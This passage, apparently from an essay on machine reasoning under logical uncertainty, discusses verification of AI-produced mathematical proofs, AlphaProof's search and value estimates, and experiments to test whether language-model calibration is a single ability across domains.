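Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that the checking must be fairly good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. He adds that a large part of the model's reasoning went into verification. This is some evidence of revision by computation, though readers had had little time to work through hundreds of difficult papers. He also quotes the prompt, which required the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. Such a prompt encourages a finished proof and leaves no obvious place for the model to report that a claim is probably true but that it can't complete one of the steps.

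Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures, together with a confidence figure for every attempt, would make a good calibration test. Suppose the model had given a confidence of 0.9 to 400 of its 4,000 attempts and 0.05 to the other 3,600. If it was calibrated, about 360 of the first group and 180 of the second would be right.

Models can also judge proofs written by others. In *“Matematicalipse”?*, an article published in translation by Superinteressante, a mathematician at Monash University describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model labeled at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. Such a label is useful only if the model applies it more often to wrong proofs than to right ones, and a single case can't show that.

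Lean removes the logical uncertainty about whether a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not the uncertainty about whether that statement and proof match the ones in the paper. Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem didn't match the written proof. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem by a different argument.

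A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's claim to have proved part of a prize problem on Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a critical physics blog, argues that the result is a kind of existence proof that the official problem statement expressly excludes. This objection concerns what the theorem achieves, so verifying every step by computer doesn't answer it.

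### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines language models with the methods of AlphaZero. It treats proving a theorem in Lean as a single-player game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the position as the current goal and the facts already proved, and the moves as tactics, which are commands that carry out a proof step. One tactic might split the goal of proving a statement for all whole numbers into two goals, proving it for 0 and proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

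The network has the same two outputs as AlphaZero's, a policy that suggests which tactics to try and a value that estimates how the proof is going. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a value near 0 means the proof is almost complete, while a large negative value means that a long way remains or that the attempt may have reached a dead end. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses both outputs. For training material, a second network translated ordinary mathematics into about 80 million Lean statements (Ju and Dong, 2026).

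AlphaProof has a graded estimate about a logical matter, revises it by searching and uses it to decide where to search next. But the estimate isn't a probability that the statement is true. Suppose each proof step subtracts 1 from the value. A goal that certainly needs 20 more steps has a value of −20. A goal with an even chance of needing 2 steps or 38 has the same value, although the number of steps is far less certain. A true statement can also have a very low value because the program can't find a proof.

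The program can try to disprove a statement as well as prove it, and comparing the statement's value with its negation's would come closer to a credence. If the statement had a value of −8 and its negation a value of −40, that would be a reason to bet on the statement. We would have to measure how reliable such bets are, as was done with chess engines and tablebases.

Whether AlphaProof is narrow depends on what counts as one task. It only searches for Lean proofs and, like Deep Blue, can't advise a tenant. But the statements it works on come from algebra, number theory, analysis and anything else that mathematicians have expressed in Lean. Even the claim that White wins from a given chess position can be written in Lean, although AlphaProof probably couldn't prove it for a middlegame.

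A system's ability to express a claim is a poor guide to its ability to judge it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems, and DeepMind used a different program for the geometry problem.

AlphaProof's value estimate and search are closely related to those in a chess engine, yet they work on far more than chess. This is evidence against the idea that game-playing methods are unsuited to uncertain logical claims, even if AlphaProof's breadth comes from its language-model side. A supporter of the divide could reasonably credit that side, since the network learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text before any of the game-playing.

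### One ability or many?

A language model that gives sensible credences about a conjecture, a chess position and a computer program may be using one ability for all three, or it may have learned separate skills within the same network. The argument about general intelligence can support the claim of a special ability only if the first is true, as was the case with people.

Some evidence suggests that language models use a shared ability to reason about logical uncertainty across domains. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, and this skill partly generalised to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. The predicted probability also rose when the researchers added a hint to a maths word problem, which suggests that the predictions depended on the information available for solving the problem as well as on its topic.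 But the predictions were less well calibrated on the new kinds of question.

The newer results look less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became overconfident after reasoning about logic, although attempting the question usually improves confidence estimates. Most of the persistent incoherence that Potash found varied from item to item, with little shared tendency to answer too high or too low. If a single mechanism produced all the estimates, we might expect similar faults everywhere.

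That argument isn't conclusive. A model with one good method of judging claims will still do worse in fields that offer less evidence, just as a doctor with one good method of diagnosis will do worse on diseases with ambiguous symptoms. Both readings predict uneven results, so a table of calibration errors by subject can't show which is right.

Training a model in one field and testing it in others would be more informative, provided the tests measured how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time in mathematics and 75% of the time in law. Calibration training on mathematics lowers its confidence to 70% in both fields. Its calibration error in law falls from 15 points to 5, but its confidence still doesn't separate right legal answers from wrong ones. A rise in AUROC on law would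 be much stronger evidence, because a uniform cut in confidence can't produce one.

Probes allow a similar experiment inside the network. The probe in Qwen3-8B worked on tests it hadn't been trained on, but those tests were also mathematics. Researchers could train a probe on mathematics and test it, without retraining, on programs, chess endings and legal arguments. Success would suggest that the network represents "this answer is probably wrong" in the same way across these fields. They would then have to alter that representation and check whether the model's confidence changed in every field, since a pattern of activity can predict errors without influencing what the model does.

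It is hard to find a field that a language model has never encountered, so the best test of range may be an invented field, such as Gabriel and Mushtaq's string puzzles. An experimenter could write new replacement rules, use exhaustive search to find which strings can reach their goals, and ask a model how likely each puzzle is to be solvable. The model should beat a simple formula that was fitted to a different set of rules and was right 81% of the time, and it should improve as it thinks for longer.

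Both readings might be right, each about a different part of the network. The network could have one mechanism for converting signs of error into a probability, and many separately learned skills for spotting those signs in algebra, code or chess positions. Training in mathematics would then improve calibration in law but barely change AUROC there. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers would be expected to show roughly the same pattern if they had mainly learned to avoid extreme probabilities.
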